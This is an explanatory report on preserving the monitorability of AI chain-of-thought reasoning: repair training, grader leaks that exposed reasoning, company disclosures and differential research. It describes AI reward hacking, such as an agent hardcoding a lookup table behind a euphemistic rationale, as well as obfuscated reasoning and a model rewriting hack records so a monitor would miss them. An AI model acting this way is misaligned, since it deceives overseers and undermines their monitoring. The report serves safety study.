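The results of repairing a damaged model are easier to interpret than those of improving an undamaged one, because the original model shows what the repair should restore. Anwar and colleagues also trained an undamaged 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, using three collections of harmful requests. Monitors read part of a CoT and predicted whether the response would be safe. The better monitor's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on safe and unsafe responses) rose from 64% to 75% on one collection, HarmBench, and by about five points on the other two. A simple classifier that used the model's activations also improved on all three.

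It is less clear whether the answers came to depend more on the reasoning. On the science questions, the share of gpt-oss-120b's CoTs with at least one passage that measurably changed the probability of the final answer rose from 42% to 43% or 46%, depending on the training settings, an increase well within the margin of error. The average length of its CoTs also grew, from 71 sentences to as many as 115, which gave them more chances to contain such a passage.

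It is also hard to tell how much this training raises the judged score of undamaged models. An appendix table gives gpt-oss-120b a score of 3.66 on the science questions after the training, which is lower than the 3.79 given in the main text for the original model. The two sets of scores presumably come from different gradings, since the paper reports an improvement.

### Openness or a good score?

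The reward depends on how well the CoT predicts what the model will do, so a model can satisfy it without becoming more open about its reasons. In the Roman numeral example, the agent's euphemistic CoT claimed that a lookup table for common numerals was the cleanest design. This misstates the agent's reason, but it predicts a hardcoded table as well as an honest CoT would, so it gets the same reward of 0.59. The penalty on private codes doesn't help, because the original model would also write a lookup table after reading this CoT.

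A model can also score well by simply stating its answer in the CoT. In the published customer-support examples, the repaired model's CoTs usually cite the internal evidence and then end with "Final answer: yes". Anwar and colleagues report that the training, which rewards consistency between CoTs and outputs, increased it in every setting. A monitor that has to stop an action benefits when the CoT announces it, but announcing a diagnosis doesn't help an investigator find out whether a patient's opinion swayed it.

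Some of the evidence counts against gaming. The training used no monitor, so the model could not learn what a particular monitor misses. In the programming task, the researchers gave the repaired model's CoTs to the damaged model and let it write the code. The damaged model solved 47.6% of the problems, against 48.2% when the repaired model wrote the code itself. So the words had kept their old meaning, and the repaired model was choosing better plans rather than inventing a private code.

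A developer would also want to know whether the training teaches the model to control what it writes in its chain of thought. *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (2026) describes a model with more controllable reasoning that was harder to monitor than the model it came from. Having the monitor reason for much longer helped in some cases but did not close the gap.

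Anwar and colleagues tested for this with the science questions from CoT-Control. After an adjustment for length, the shortened gpt-oss-120b followed instructions about its reasoning 6.1% of the time before the repair and 6.0% or 7.0% after it, depending on how much the repair allowed its outputs to change. The repair therefore did not meaningfully increase the model's control over its reasoning. It also did not reverse the effect of shortening, which had roughly doubled that control from the original model's rate of 3.2%. They ran the test only on this model, not on the two that had learned to obfuscate, where it would have been most informative.

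To catch a false reason, researchers have to change the circumstances and see whether the stated reason still predicts what the model does. If the tests used XIX, XC and CDIV instead, a reader who believed the euphemism would expect much the same table of common numerals, but the agent would put in the three new ones. Counterfactual simulation training, which Peter Hase and Christopher Potts proposed in 2026, turns this kind of test into a reward. The model is rewarded when its CoT lets a second model predict how it would answer altered versions of the question. That is closer to faithfulness than predicting a single output. It puts a reader back into the reward, so a model might learn to write for that reader, but the reward is for being understood correctly, not for looking innocent.

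### Would it work on a frontier model?

Anwar and colleagues trained models of up to 120 billion parameters and repaired damage that they had deliberately created. They leave open whether the gains extend to failures that arise naturally in stronger agents, and whether they would last through further training or pressure to evade a monitor. A model that obeys 6% of instructions about its reasoning also has little ability to fake openness. GPT-6 Astra, which scores about 60% on OpenAI's version of the test, might be able to game a reward for informative text much more easily.

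Tasks that a model can do without a CoT pose a further difficulty. If the model gives the same output whatever its CoT contains, every CoT predicts that output equally well and the reward is 0. An agent that hardcodes the same answers on every attempt would therefore gain nothing by admitting it. The penalty on private codes makes this worse, since it discourages the model from making its output depend on the text in new ways. As a result, the method provides the least training signal on the tasks where better pretraining has reduced monitorability the most.

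*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) addresses that dependence by changing RL so that information relevant to the answer has to pass through the CoT rather than going straight from the prompt to the answer. This made shortcuts and hacks more visible in the CoT in arithmetic with hints, code repair with a hackable reward, and a set of mathematics problems. Using the method on a frontier model would presumably mean spending compute on written steps that the model could have skipped.

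The evidence so far is better for repairing reasoning that training has damaged than for routinely training it to be informative. Both uses reward the content of the CoT, so the developer can no longer say that it put no direct pressure on the text. A convincing trial would start with a model like Astra, test it on influences and misbehaviour absent from the training, and then continue ordinary RL to see whether the improvement lasts.

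## What have developers done to preserve monitorability?

Before releasing its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, OpenAI decided not to train the chain of thought to follow its policies or please users. It explained in the announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), that the model had to write its thoughts unaltered for the company to be able to read them. OpenAI also didn't want users to see reasoning that hadn't been trained to be acceptable, so it hid the raw text and showed a summary written by a model.

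Hiding the chain of thought removes one source of pressure to train it, because customers can't complain about rude or alarming passages they never see. But OpenAI also cited competitive advantage as a reason for hiding it, since rivals can train their own models on published reasoning. The decision also left outsiders unable to check whether the chain of thought was really free of such pressure.

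OpenAI also did not explain how far the policy went. In the same announcement, it reported that it had taught the model its safety rules and how to reason about them. Such training presumably shapes a model's CoT, even if no reward depends on the text.

### Rewards that read the reasoning by mistake

A developer can break its own rule through an ordinary software error. Each RL task comes with code that sends the model's attempt to a grader, which may be a program or another model. If the code sends the reasoning as well as the answer, the reward can depend on the reasoning too.

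Anthropic disclosed such an error in its April 2026 *Alignment Risk Update* for Claude Mythos Preview. It estimated that reward code had access to the CoT in about 8% of the model's RL episodes (attempts at a task). The affected tasks involved office work, operating a computer through its graphical interface, and some science and mathematics. Some of the graders were preference models, which score responses by how much people would probably like them, so they could have rewarded reasoning for looking good.

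The same error had affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a separate, earlier bug that exposed the reasoning in less than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's episodes, mostly near the end of training. Before that, Anthropic had exposed Claude Opus 4's reasoning, apparently because it had not decided whether to avoid doing so.

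In the same post, Redwood praised OpenAI for seemingly keeping its models' reasoning free of such pressure. OpenAI later built an automated system to search for the error, ran it on past training, and found that some of its graders had been reading the CoT too. Outside specialists who followed the subject closely had not been able to tell. Redwood Research reports that the affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's attempts.

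Anthropic revised its figures in August. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes the new estimates, which appear below with OpenAI's.

| Model | Share of RL attempts with exposed reasoning |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.1% (about 8% in April) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% |

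The estimate for Mythos Preview fell, but the problem turned out to affect more models, including two released in June, after Anthropic's first disclosure. Anthropic admitted that it had found more leaks after believing it had removed almost all of them. According to Webull, the 2.7% figure is a lower bound, and new controls are meant to bring the share below 0.1%.

The larger leaks should have been easy to find. Redwood suggests having someone read 100 random inputs to the reward code. If 8% of all inputs contain reasoning, the chance that none of the 100 does is $0.92^{100}$, or about 1 in 4,000. At Anthropic's new target of 0.1%, the same check would miss the problem about 90% of the time. For small leaks, Redwood proposes an automated test in which the developer changes only the CoT and sees whether the reward changes. Redwood guesses that setting up a process to catch most faulty tasks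 would have taken one person a couple of weeks.

### Did the mistakes do any damage?

In April, Anthropic did not know whether the error had significantly affected Mythos Preview's reasoning. The model solved mathematics problems just as well when Anthropic replaced its reasoning with a paraphrase, which suggests it was not using a private code. But the paraphrase test can't detect whether a model has learned to leave things out of its reasoning. By August, according to thezvi, Anthropic believed the exposure had substantially damaged the model's monitorability, as measured in SHADE-Arena, although it saw no sign that the model's reasoning had become less faithful.

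OpenAI found no comparable damage. Letting the grader see the CoT had no easily measured effect on the rewards, and OpenAI's monitorability score stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also reran the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found the score unaffected, but did not repeat this for GPT-5.4 Thinking. The two companies used different tests, so their results don't show how much exposure is safe.

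An average score can also miss a rare change. Redwood imagines a model that mentions a desire for power in 0.1% of the attempts that the faulty grader scores, and loses reward only in those. With that grader scoring 1.5% of all attempts, the model would lose reward in about 15 attempts per million. The average reward would hardly change, but a frontier training run is so large that the model might still learn not to mention the desire. Redwood put the chance that OpenAI's models had learned to suppress something like this at perhaps 3%. Such a model would probably still reveal a harmful plan that it was carrying out, so the developer would mainly lose early evidence that the model had bad goals.

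Redwood also warns against focusing too much on these accidents. Developers train new models partly on the output of old ones, which may pass on reasoning that is hard to monitor, and rewarding answers can also change the reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt suspects that Claude models write out less of their reasoning than OpenAI's models do, largely because Claude models don't distinguish strongly between the reasoning and the answer. Training on the answer would then shape both. If he is right, a company could prevent all of these accidents and still have most of the monitorability problem.

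To guard against subtler pressure of this kind, Anthropic uses monitors to find bad behaviour in training but does not reward the model for passing them. When it finds a serious problem, it writes a simple test that recreates the problem and develops a fix against that test, using a third, separate set of training data. It can then use the monitors as a fresh check on whether the fix worked.

Anthropic asked Mythos Preview to rewrite records of reward hacking so that a training monitor would be less likely to flag them. With a single attempt, the model never got a hack rated below the level that counts as a severe issue. With up to 50 attempts and access to the monitor's reasoning, it succeeded for about 40% of the hacks.

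### What companies now publish

The leading developers now report on monitorability when they release a model, usually in a safety document called a system card. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, in March 2026, was the first to report how much better a monitor does when it reads the CoT as well as the actions. Google DeepMind reported in October that Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than its past models, though its reasoning was still legible and informative. Gemini 4 Argon had no more control over its CoT than Gemini 3.1 Pro at the same length. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 had slightly more control over its CoT than Mythos Preview.

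Companies differ in how much they rely on the CoT. OpenAI calls preserving monitorability a core goal of its research. Anthropic wrote in April that it had little confidence in any frontier model to describe its reasoning completely and accurately. Its assessment rests on a weaker claim, that Mythos Preview probably can't do sophisticated step-by-step reasoning about something without mentioning it in its text. Redwood noted that Anthropic's case for safety depended little on the CoT, so protecting it had not been a top priority.

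Keeping reasoning readable is useful only if developers also monitor it. Davies and Bearman recount that OpenAI said its CoT monitor would probably have caught the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July, but the monitor wasn't running at the time. OpenAI has since extended monitoring to all use of Astra with tools, both internally and by customers, which it says takes significant computing power.

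The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026), published in January, sets out four norms. Three cover evaluations, training and architecture. The fourth is that developers should treat monitorability as a key safety feature and let the scores guide their decisions. For example, they might reject a change that makes a model slightly more capable but its reasoning much less legible. That decision is easy, but the brief gives no guidance on a change that makes a model much more capable and moderately less monitorable, which is closer to the choice OpenAI faced with Astra.

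The norms are also heavily qualified. Developers should report results "as appropriate" and follow the norms on training and architecture "all else equal". The Forum adds that other considerations may override its advice, and that rewarding good reasoning steps may turn out to be right even if it makes monitoring worse. These scientific reservations are reasonable, but they make it almost impossible to say that a company has broken a norm.

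### Five things to disclose

Jacob Davies and Oliver Guest presented a more specific proposal, an earlier version of Davies and Bearman's *Transparency Disclosures*, at a workshop at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in July 2026. It asked companies to give outsiders access to the raw CoT and to publish four indicators. After the dispute over Astra's design, the November version extended the access requirement to include details of the architecture and counted that requirement as a fifth indicator.

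| Indicator | What the developer would disclose |
|---|---|
| Access and architecture | Raw reasoning and relevant design details, to qualified outsiders |
| Naturalness | A legibility score from 0 to 4 for several types of task |
| Faithfulness | Results of separate tests for rationalization, text that does no work, and hidden codes |
| Detection | The share of harmful behaviour that the monitoring system misses |
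| Uplift | How much better a monitor does with the CoT than with actions alone |

Davies and Bearman audited OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind against this list, using documents published up to mid-October. All three fully disclosed uplift but got only partial marks for everything else. A partial mark usually meant that the company tested a single area, gave only a summary, or published the result in a research paper rather than a system card. The companies also use different tests and definitions, so a reader can't rank their models by monitorability.

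The proposal deliberately doesn't prescribe particular tests. This makes the indicators harder to game and lets companies adopt better methods, but it does little to make results comparable. The proposal also leaves out optimization pressure on the reasoning, because outsiders often can't verify it and companies consider their training methods commercially sensitive. The indicators would therefore show that monitorability had fallen, but not whether a company had broken the rule against grading the reasoning.

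### Calls for a joint commitment

OpenAI's disclosures about Astra drew a lot of criticism, but the company still released the model. Davies and Bearman conclude that damage to a company's reputation may not be enough to make it preserve monitorability. In September and October, several researchers proposed commitments that would bind companies more tightly.

Greenblatt and two colleagues at Redwood asked each company to publish figures for depth and to say in advance which architectures might harm monitorability, what evidence would rule this out, and how it would weigh the harm against better performance. Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan of Google DeepMind proposed keeping transparent architectures through company commitments or possibly regulation. Under their proposal, a developer would have to show that monitoring would not suffer before moving away from the CoT. They also called for closer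 scrutiny of whether training encourages opaque reasoning.

Mikita Balesni, a co-lead author of the 2025 position paper, had by then joined OpenAI and was working with other companies on commitments to preserve monitorability. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi recounts that Balesni publicly backed a proposal to avoid reasoning in activations, calling it one of the most important things the industry could do to reduce the risk of human extinction.

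Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as OpenAI has, must send the EU's AI Office a report by the time they put a model on the market. Each report must include five random samples of inputs and outputs from every relevant evaluation, according to TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026). These samples let an outsider check some of a company's results, but they don't show how the company trained the model's reasoning.

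### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed Balesni, his co-author Tomek Korbak and a third safety researcher, Jasmine Wang. All three had been pressing for more cooperation between companies on safety and had warned colleagues about possible new architectures that would make models more capable but harder to understand.

OpenAI suspected three of its researchers of leaking information about its model designs to a safety researcher outside the company, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a report from the Wall Street Journal. Security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their messages to the safety researcher to disappear. OpenAI dismissed them a week later.

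The researchers say they never received a written explanation and that each heard a different reason. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* describes these reasons. OpenAI told Korbak that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, the research group investigating the Hugging Face incident. He was OpenAI's main technical contact for that investigation and replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni heard that he had spoken too much to outside safety groups, but he denies sharing any company secrets. Wang heard that she had opened an executive's email. She says OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, that she had asked to have it removed, and that she reported the mistake within minutes.

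On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety bodies. They feared the dismissals would discourage others from speaking up, and urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors work inside the company. Korbak wrote that he believed he was fired for warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' thinking, according to Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

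OpenAI rejected this the next day. In a statement printed in full in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders said that the three had violated clear policies on sensitive information, that the breach went beyond what the letter described, and that they were not fired for raising safety concerns. The Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) points out that OpenAI did not say specifically what the three had done. Outsiders have no good way to decide between the two accounts.

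OpenAI agreed with one demand in the letter. It said that preserving monitorability "requires an industry-wide commitment, including from OpenAI", and that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. It did not name a level of monitorability below which it would refuse to release a model.

Whoever is right, the dispute shows one reason any joint commitment would be hard to negotiate. Staff at rival companies cannot agree on limits to architecture without discussing their designs, which are among the information their employers guard most closely. Balesni says he removed sensitive details before sharing material. Unless companies agree on what staff may share, the people best placed to negotiate a commitment risk their jobs by doing so.

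### How could outsiders check a promise?

Companies have some reason not to grade the CoT, because doing so could ruin a monitor they use to find faults in their models. But, as with architecture, a company that grades the CoT keeps the gains while others share the risk. Suppose breaking a rule against grading is worth $10 million to a company and getting caught would cost it $100 million. Breaking the rule pays if the chance of getting caught is below 10%. That chance may now be far lower, since companies took so long to notice their own accidental breaches. A company that follows the rule also can't prove that it does, so following it does little to reassure competitors.

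Access to the raw CoT would let outsiders repeat a company's tests for legibility, detection and uplift. METR has already examined raw reasoning from several developers' internal models under agreed terms. Such tests can reveal a decline but not its cause. To find out whether rewards depend on the reasoning, an evaluator would need to run something like Redwood's automated test on the company's reward code. An evaluator working inside the company could do this and publish only the result, keeping the code secret.

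Architecture is harder to check because companies keep it secret. In October, Anthropic agreed to give METR staff access much like an employee's, but told its own employees not to share model architectures with them. It said it would generally try to share such details with evaluators when they were highly relevant to a risk assessment. OpenAI ran a pilot that brought researchers from METR and Redwood inside the company, and METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share. A verified figure for opaque serial depth would reveal less than a full description of the design, but would still show whether a company had greatly increased how much reasoning a model can do between tokens.

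None of these checks would catch indirect pressure. A reward based only on the answer passes Redwood's test, even if it trains the model to leave things out of its reasoning. Davies and Bearman suggest that companies report faithfulness before and after the later stages of training, which would show whether those stages made it worse. Outsiders would need access to the earlier version of the model to confirm the comparison.

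## What makes a property a good target for differential research?

Researchers and funders who want to protect monitorability could spend the same time and money on other safety problems. One way to choose is to ask which work would improve safety more than it speeds up dangerous progress. This idea behind differential research is older than language models.

### From dangerous technologies to AI safety

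The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the idea in *Existential Risks* (2002) as differential technological development. He thought that no ban on a commercially valuable technology would be completely effective, and that for some technologies a single violation could be fatal. But people can influence how fast technologies arrive and in what order, so he proposed slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that make other technologies less dangerous. In biotechnology, for example, this would mean promoting vaccines and sensors while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

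The strategy can work even if nobody can stop a technology for good. In a passage from *Superintelligence* (2014) quoted in the introductory post *Differential technological development*, Bostrom considers the conjecture that people will eventually obtain every important capability unless research stops. He argues that even then, it matters when a technology arrives, who develops it and in what context. Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* gives the example of quantum computers, which will eventually be able to break nearly all current encryption, so cryptographers are trying to get resistant methods into use first.

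Sandberg notes that one technology can reduce the risk from another by modifying it, protecting people from it, or replacing it. Work on monitorability can do any of these. Training a model to reason more openly modifies the model, while a better monitor protects people without changing the model. A transformer that reasons in text could replace one that reasons in its activations.

It is often hard to tell which technologies reduce risk. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, gives the example of a missile shield, which looks defensive but could make a country more willing to strike first. In 2002, Bostrom counted superintelligence among the technologies most worth promoting, because it could help with other dangers. Nielsen suspects that few people would now agree, and recommends that independent evaluators regularly reassess which technologies count as differential.

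In AI safety, the idea usually applies to research on a single kind of system. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) ask whether a method improves the balance between a model's safety and its general capabilities. Suppose one method raises a safety score from 60 to 70 and leaves the model's accuracy on ordinary tasks unchanged. Another raises the safety score by the same amount, but also raises accuracy from 50% to 65%. They call the gain in accuracy a capabilities externality, also known as capabilities spillover. Greater capability can help or harm safety, so it's less clear that the second method makes the model safer overall.

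Truthfulness is one of their examples. A model can become more truthful by knowing more facts, by judging its own uncertainty better, or by being more honest about what it believes. Knowing more facts is ordinary capability progress, so they advise safety researchers to work on the other two. They also ask researchers to report how a method affects both safety and capability, so others can see whether the improvement was differential.

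### A test for what scaling will deliver

This advice concerns the effects of a particular method. A researcher choosing a problem also needs to know whether it will go away as models improve. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, propose a way to estimate this from existing models. The title means presenting capability gains as safety progress.

They start with a table of scores for many models on many capability benchmarks, such as tests of mathematics, medicine and common sense. They rescale each benchmark so that its average across the models is 0 and its variance is 1. If $z_{ij}$ is the rescaled score of model $i$ on benchmark $j$, the model's capability score is

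$$s_i = \sum_j w_j z_{ij}.$$

The weights $w_j$ come from principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination that spreads the models out the most. A benchmark whose scores rise and fall with the others usually gets a large weight. If there are only two benchmarks and their scores rise together, they get equal weights. Across 12 benchmarks and 26 chat models, this one combined score captured about 71% of the variation in performance.

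The researchers then rank the models by capability and by a safety measure, with higher always meaning safer, and calculate how well the rankings agree. For $n$ models without ties, this rank correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks. It runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. Ren and colleagues call a correlation low if it is below 0.4. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another.

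Here is an invented example with five models.

| Model | Capability score | Avoids common misconceptions | Resists jailbreaks | Resists flattering users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3.1 | 41% | 62% | 78% |
| B | −1.2 | 58% | 55% | 81% |
| C | 0.1 | 52% | 74% | 70% |
| D | 1.4 | 70% | 48% | 61% |
| E | 2.8 | 83% | 67% | 44% |
| **Correlation with capability** | | **0.9** | **0.1** | **−0.9** |

For jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards), the models' ranks from worst to best are 3, 2, 5, 1 and 4, while their capability ranks are 1 to 5. The differences are 2, 0, 2, 3 and 1, and their squares add up to 18. The correlation is therefore 1 − (6 × 18)/120, or 0.1.

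More capable models are much better at avoiding misconceptions, so this ability will probably improve anyway as developers build better models. A safety researcher who spends two years on a method for improving it may find that the next model does just as well without the method. Resistance to jailbreaks has little to do with capability here, so it probably won't improve without work aimed at it. Resistance to flattery declines as models become more capable, so it is the most urgent of the three to work on if a remedy can be found.

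The results included all three patterns. The correlation with capability was 0.81 for TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, −0.67 for resisting flattery, and −0.88 for not knowing facts useful for biological weapons. About half of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with capability. Scores on many also rose with training compute, so Ren and colleagues expect further scaling to raise them.

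They did not test monitorability. Their analysis left out transparency and several other areas of safety because these had no well-established benchmarks at the time.

### What a correlation can't show

A commenter on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a post about the paper, objected that correlations across existing models reflect what their developers did. Newer models tend to be more capable, and their developers may also have put more safety work into them. Capability and safety would then rise together even if capability did nothing for safety. If developers started removing knowledge about weapons from their best models, the strongly negative correlation between capability and safety in that area could turn positive. One of the paper's researchers agreed that the correlations aren't causal and may not hold for future models, but defended them as a practical starting point.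 He thought the method made most sense for models trained with similar techniques.

This problem is serious for monitorability because a training pressure shared by all the leading developers, such as pressure for brevity, could produce the same correlation as capability itself.

A correlation also doesn't show how much an intervention could achieve. According to *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, training aimed at safety reduced agents' vulnerability substantially more than general scaling would predict. A forecast based only on the trend across models would therefore have underestimated the effect of this training.

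Small samples are another weakness. If the rankings in the invented example were random, a correlation of at least 0.9, positive or negative, would occur one time in 12. Real studies have similar problems. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) measured how often models correctly judged harmless records of agents' behaviour to be harmless. The correlation with general knowledge was 0.85 across their first nine models, but 0.16 across 20 models. Few developers publish monitorability scores, and those that do use different tests, so a reliable correlation would be hard to obtain.

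Rank correlations also don't measure the size of an effect. Five models that score 70.1%, 70.2%, 70.3%, 70.4% and 70.5% in order of capability have a rank correlation of 1, but scaling has raised the score by only 0.4 percentage points. Even a large improvement could come too late. Bostrom's argument was about the order in which technologies arrive, so it may be worth bringing a safety property forward by two years if models become dangerous during those two years.

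How strongly a property correlates with accuracy can depend on how it is measured. Ren and colleagues tested two ways of scoring whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right. The Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, and the other measure had one of 0.20. The Brier score improves when a model gets more answers right, even if the model is no better at judging its own uncertainty. Lanham and colleagues' measure of faithfulness has the opposite flaw, because it makes accurate models look unfaithful.

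Even when a property's correlation with capability is near zero, risk may grow as models become more capable. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that GPT-5 may be judged less safe than GPT-2 because it can help with things like weapon design that GPT-2 could not do. Similarly, a monitor that misses 5% of sabotage attempts leaves more risk when the model is capable of worse sabotage. Monitorability may therefore have to rise with capability to keep the risk constant.

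### Five criteria

Ren and colleagues' test covers only part of what makes a problem worth choosing. Hendrycks and Mazeika also look at how much risk a solution would remove, how much progress extra resources would buy, and how few people are already working on the problem. Sandbrink et al. (2024), in *Risk-sensitive innovation*, add that the strategy is useful only if people can anticipate a technology's effects and change when it arrives. Together, these sources suggest that a property is a good target if:

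- it matters for safety
- scaling will not supply it anyway
- someone can act on it
- researchers can measure it
- others will neglect it.

Whether the work itself makes models more capable, and how long its benefits last, are separate questions that need their own evidence.

### Does monitorability meet them?

**Monitorability matters for safety** because it helps with many kinds of failure. Hendrycks and Mazeika consider a problem more important if it affects many of the ways AI could cause a catastrophe, and a readable CoT can reveal cheating, sabotage and deception before anyone has designed a test for them. It also helps people work out afterwards what went wrong, as in the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. But it only makes misbehaviour easier to find, so someone has to run the monitor and respond to what it flags. A monitor can also catch some misbehaviour from actions alone,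 so the benefit of monitorability depends on how much more a monitor catches by reading the reasoning.

**Scaling does not reliably improve monitorability.** The effect depends on what developers scale up. Longer thinking and ordinary RL have often made models easier to monitor, but better pretraining seems to have made them harder to monitor. Comparisons across models also give conflicting results. After GPT-6 Astra, better reasoning models seem unlikely to bring better monitorability with them, though this was a reasonable hope in 2025.

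**Whether anyone can act on the property** is the most doubtful point. A property that scaling erodes clearly needs deliberate work to preserve, but whatever erodes it may also defeat that work. A strongly negative correlation with capability doesn't settle whether the work can succeed. Knowledge about biological weapons grows with capability, yet researchers can try to remove it because a model can do most of its work without it. But a model uses its ability to compute without writing anything down on nearly every task, so developers can't remove that ability without making the model worse at most of what people want from it.

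Developers have more influence over what a model writes when it doesn't need to write out its reasoning. They can fix faulty rewards, relax the pressure for brevity and train on different tasks. Ren and colleagues suggest a demanding standard for such work, which is to find training methods that make a safety property improve as models become more capable. Xiong and colleagues' results on instruction-following problems are a small step in that direction.

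Developers can also decline to build models that reason in their activations, but this depends on restraint by every leading company. In Sandberg's survey of past bans, the ones that worked were mostly those where the technology needed large, visible facilities, few people wanted it, or a single authority enforced the ban. Training a frontier model takes enormous facilities, but outsiders can't see the architecture, and developers have a strong incentive to improve it. Nielsen thinks Bostrom was too dismissive of imperfect bans, comparing them to door locks that won't stop a determined burglar but are still worth having. A partial agreement could still delay the shift to less monitorable designs.

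Research needs less agreement than restraint does. Sandberg observes that a useful safety technology can succeed even if most funders wrongly reject it, because it takes only one funder to get it built. A single group could develop a better monitor or a way to repair obfuscated reasoning, and every developer could then use it. This favours work on methods and tools over work that helps only if every company exercises restraint.

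**Researchers can measure monitorability** better than many safety properties, though not yet well. OpenAI's g-mean² avoids one common flaw by giving a score of 0 to a monitor that always raises the alarm. R-Judge, a benchmark on which models judge whether an agent's behaviour was unsafe, has that flaw. Wang, Han and colleagues found that a model that always answers "unsafe" gets 0.69 on its main score, higher than five of the 21 models they tested. However, g-mean² scores are much more reliable for comparing two versions of one model than for comparing models from different companies.

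**Others will neglect only some of the work.** Developers want readable reasoning anyway, because it helps them find faults in their models. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and AISI already put considerable effort into measuring monitorability, so one more general benchmark would probably add little. Companies are more likely to neglect measures that reduce performance, such as accepting longer reasoning or rejecting a more efficient architecture.

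In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom explains why even a fairly altruistic developer may go ahead with a technology that does more harm than good: the developer may believe that a rival would otherwise build it and the harm would happen anyway. A company deciding whether to adopt latent reasoning could argue the same way. Outside researchers and funders could therefore do most good by making restraint less burdensome or easier to verify, for example by finding ways to keep reasoning informative with less computing power, or to check a model's opaque depth without revealing its design.

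## Does research on legible reasoning also advance capabilities?

A way to keep reasoning informative with less computing power would make restraint easier, but it would also make powerful models cheaper to run, so developers with no interest in monitoring would adopt it too. Much of the work on legible reasoning similarly serves both monitoring and capabilities. Whether it counts as differential depends on how much general capability it adds (its capabilities spillover) and on whether developers would have made the same advances anyway.

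### The case that it is differential

Ought, a machine-learning lab, made an early case for process supervision in *Supervise Process, Not Outcomes* (2022), two years before the first reasoning models. It distinguished two ways to build an AI system. In an outcome-based system, developers adjust all the parts together until the final results score well. In a process-based system, people break the task into steps that make sense on their own and judge each step. With no record of earlier launches to go by, engineers trusted the James Webb Space Telescope in this second way, because they understood each part and how the parts fitted together.

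Ought saw two advantages in supervising the process: it leaves the system no final score to game, and it works where nobody can collect outcomes. Developers can easily measure whether a system keeps people watching videos or persuades them in a short conversation. They can't easily measure whether it gives good advice on policy or forecasts the next 30 years well. If AI learns only from outcomes, it will improve faster at the first kind of task than at the second. Ought called the remedy better "differential capabilities", meaning that it wanted to advance capabilities selectively. It built Elicit, a research assistant for reviewing scientific literature, along these lines.

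Ought also expected the readable approach to come under pressure, because anyone who has a system made of meaningful parts can improve it on a given metric by training all the parts together. The parts then gradually lose their separate meanings. Better process-based methods would reduce the temptation to do this, but they would need to be ready before outcome-based systems caused serious trouble. Ought wanted to limit how much a system computes in a form that nobody can read, and the argument against latent reasoning has the same aim.

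Ought's advice on rewards seems to contradict that of Korbak and colleagues, since judging each step puts direct optimization pressure on the reasoning. But a purely process-based system doesn't reward the final result, so the model gains nothing by cheating and hiding it. Today's reasoning models write in steps but are rewarded for outcomes. If a developer also grades the steps, the two rewards may conflict, which is what led to obfuscation in the experiments. Ought's argument therefore supports building systems that work in readable steps, but it doesn't show that grading the steps of an outcome-trained model is safe.

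According to *Thoughts on Process-Based Supervision*, Holden Karnofsky, who also wrote in favour of the idea, got it mainly from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. In 2023 Christiano made a related argument about language model agents such as AutoGPT, a program that repeatedly asks a language model for the next step towards a goal. A person would probably approve of each step, and people can read what passes between steps. If such agents improve, a weaker underlying model can be just as useful. Christiano thought a weaker model was less likely to pursue other aims after behaving well in training. He concluded that, at any fixed level of capability, it is safer to get more of that capability from readable steps and less from a larger model.

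He accepted that better agents would attract investment and leave less time to prepare. But he also thought that progress made early uses up easy improvements that would otherwise arrive in a rush later. Suppose a piece of work speeds AI up by $a$ days now, a share $c$ of that time comes back as slower progress later, and a later day is worth $v$ times as much for safety as a day now. The net cost, in present days, is then

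$$a(1 - cv).$$

Christiano guessed that, for agents, half the time lost to acceleration would be regained later, and he valued a later day at about twice a present one, or more. With $c = 0.5$ and $v = 2$, the net loss is zero. He found anything from 0 to 0.9 plausible for $c$. If $v$ stays at 2, a one-day acceleration loses a full day when $c = 0$ and gains 0.8 of a day when $c = 0.9$. Nobody has measured either number, so the formula mainly shows that spillover need not be harmful. Christiano leaned slightly towards thinking better agents were a net benefit, but he strongly discouraged anyone from working on them for the sake of safety, because commercial developers were already looking for the same improvements.

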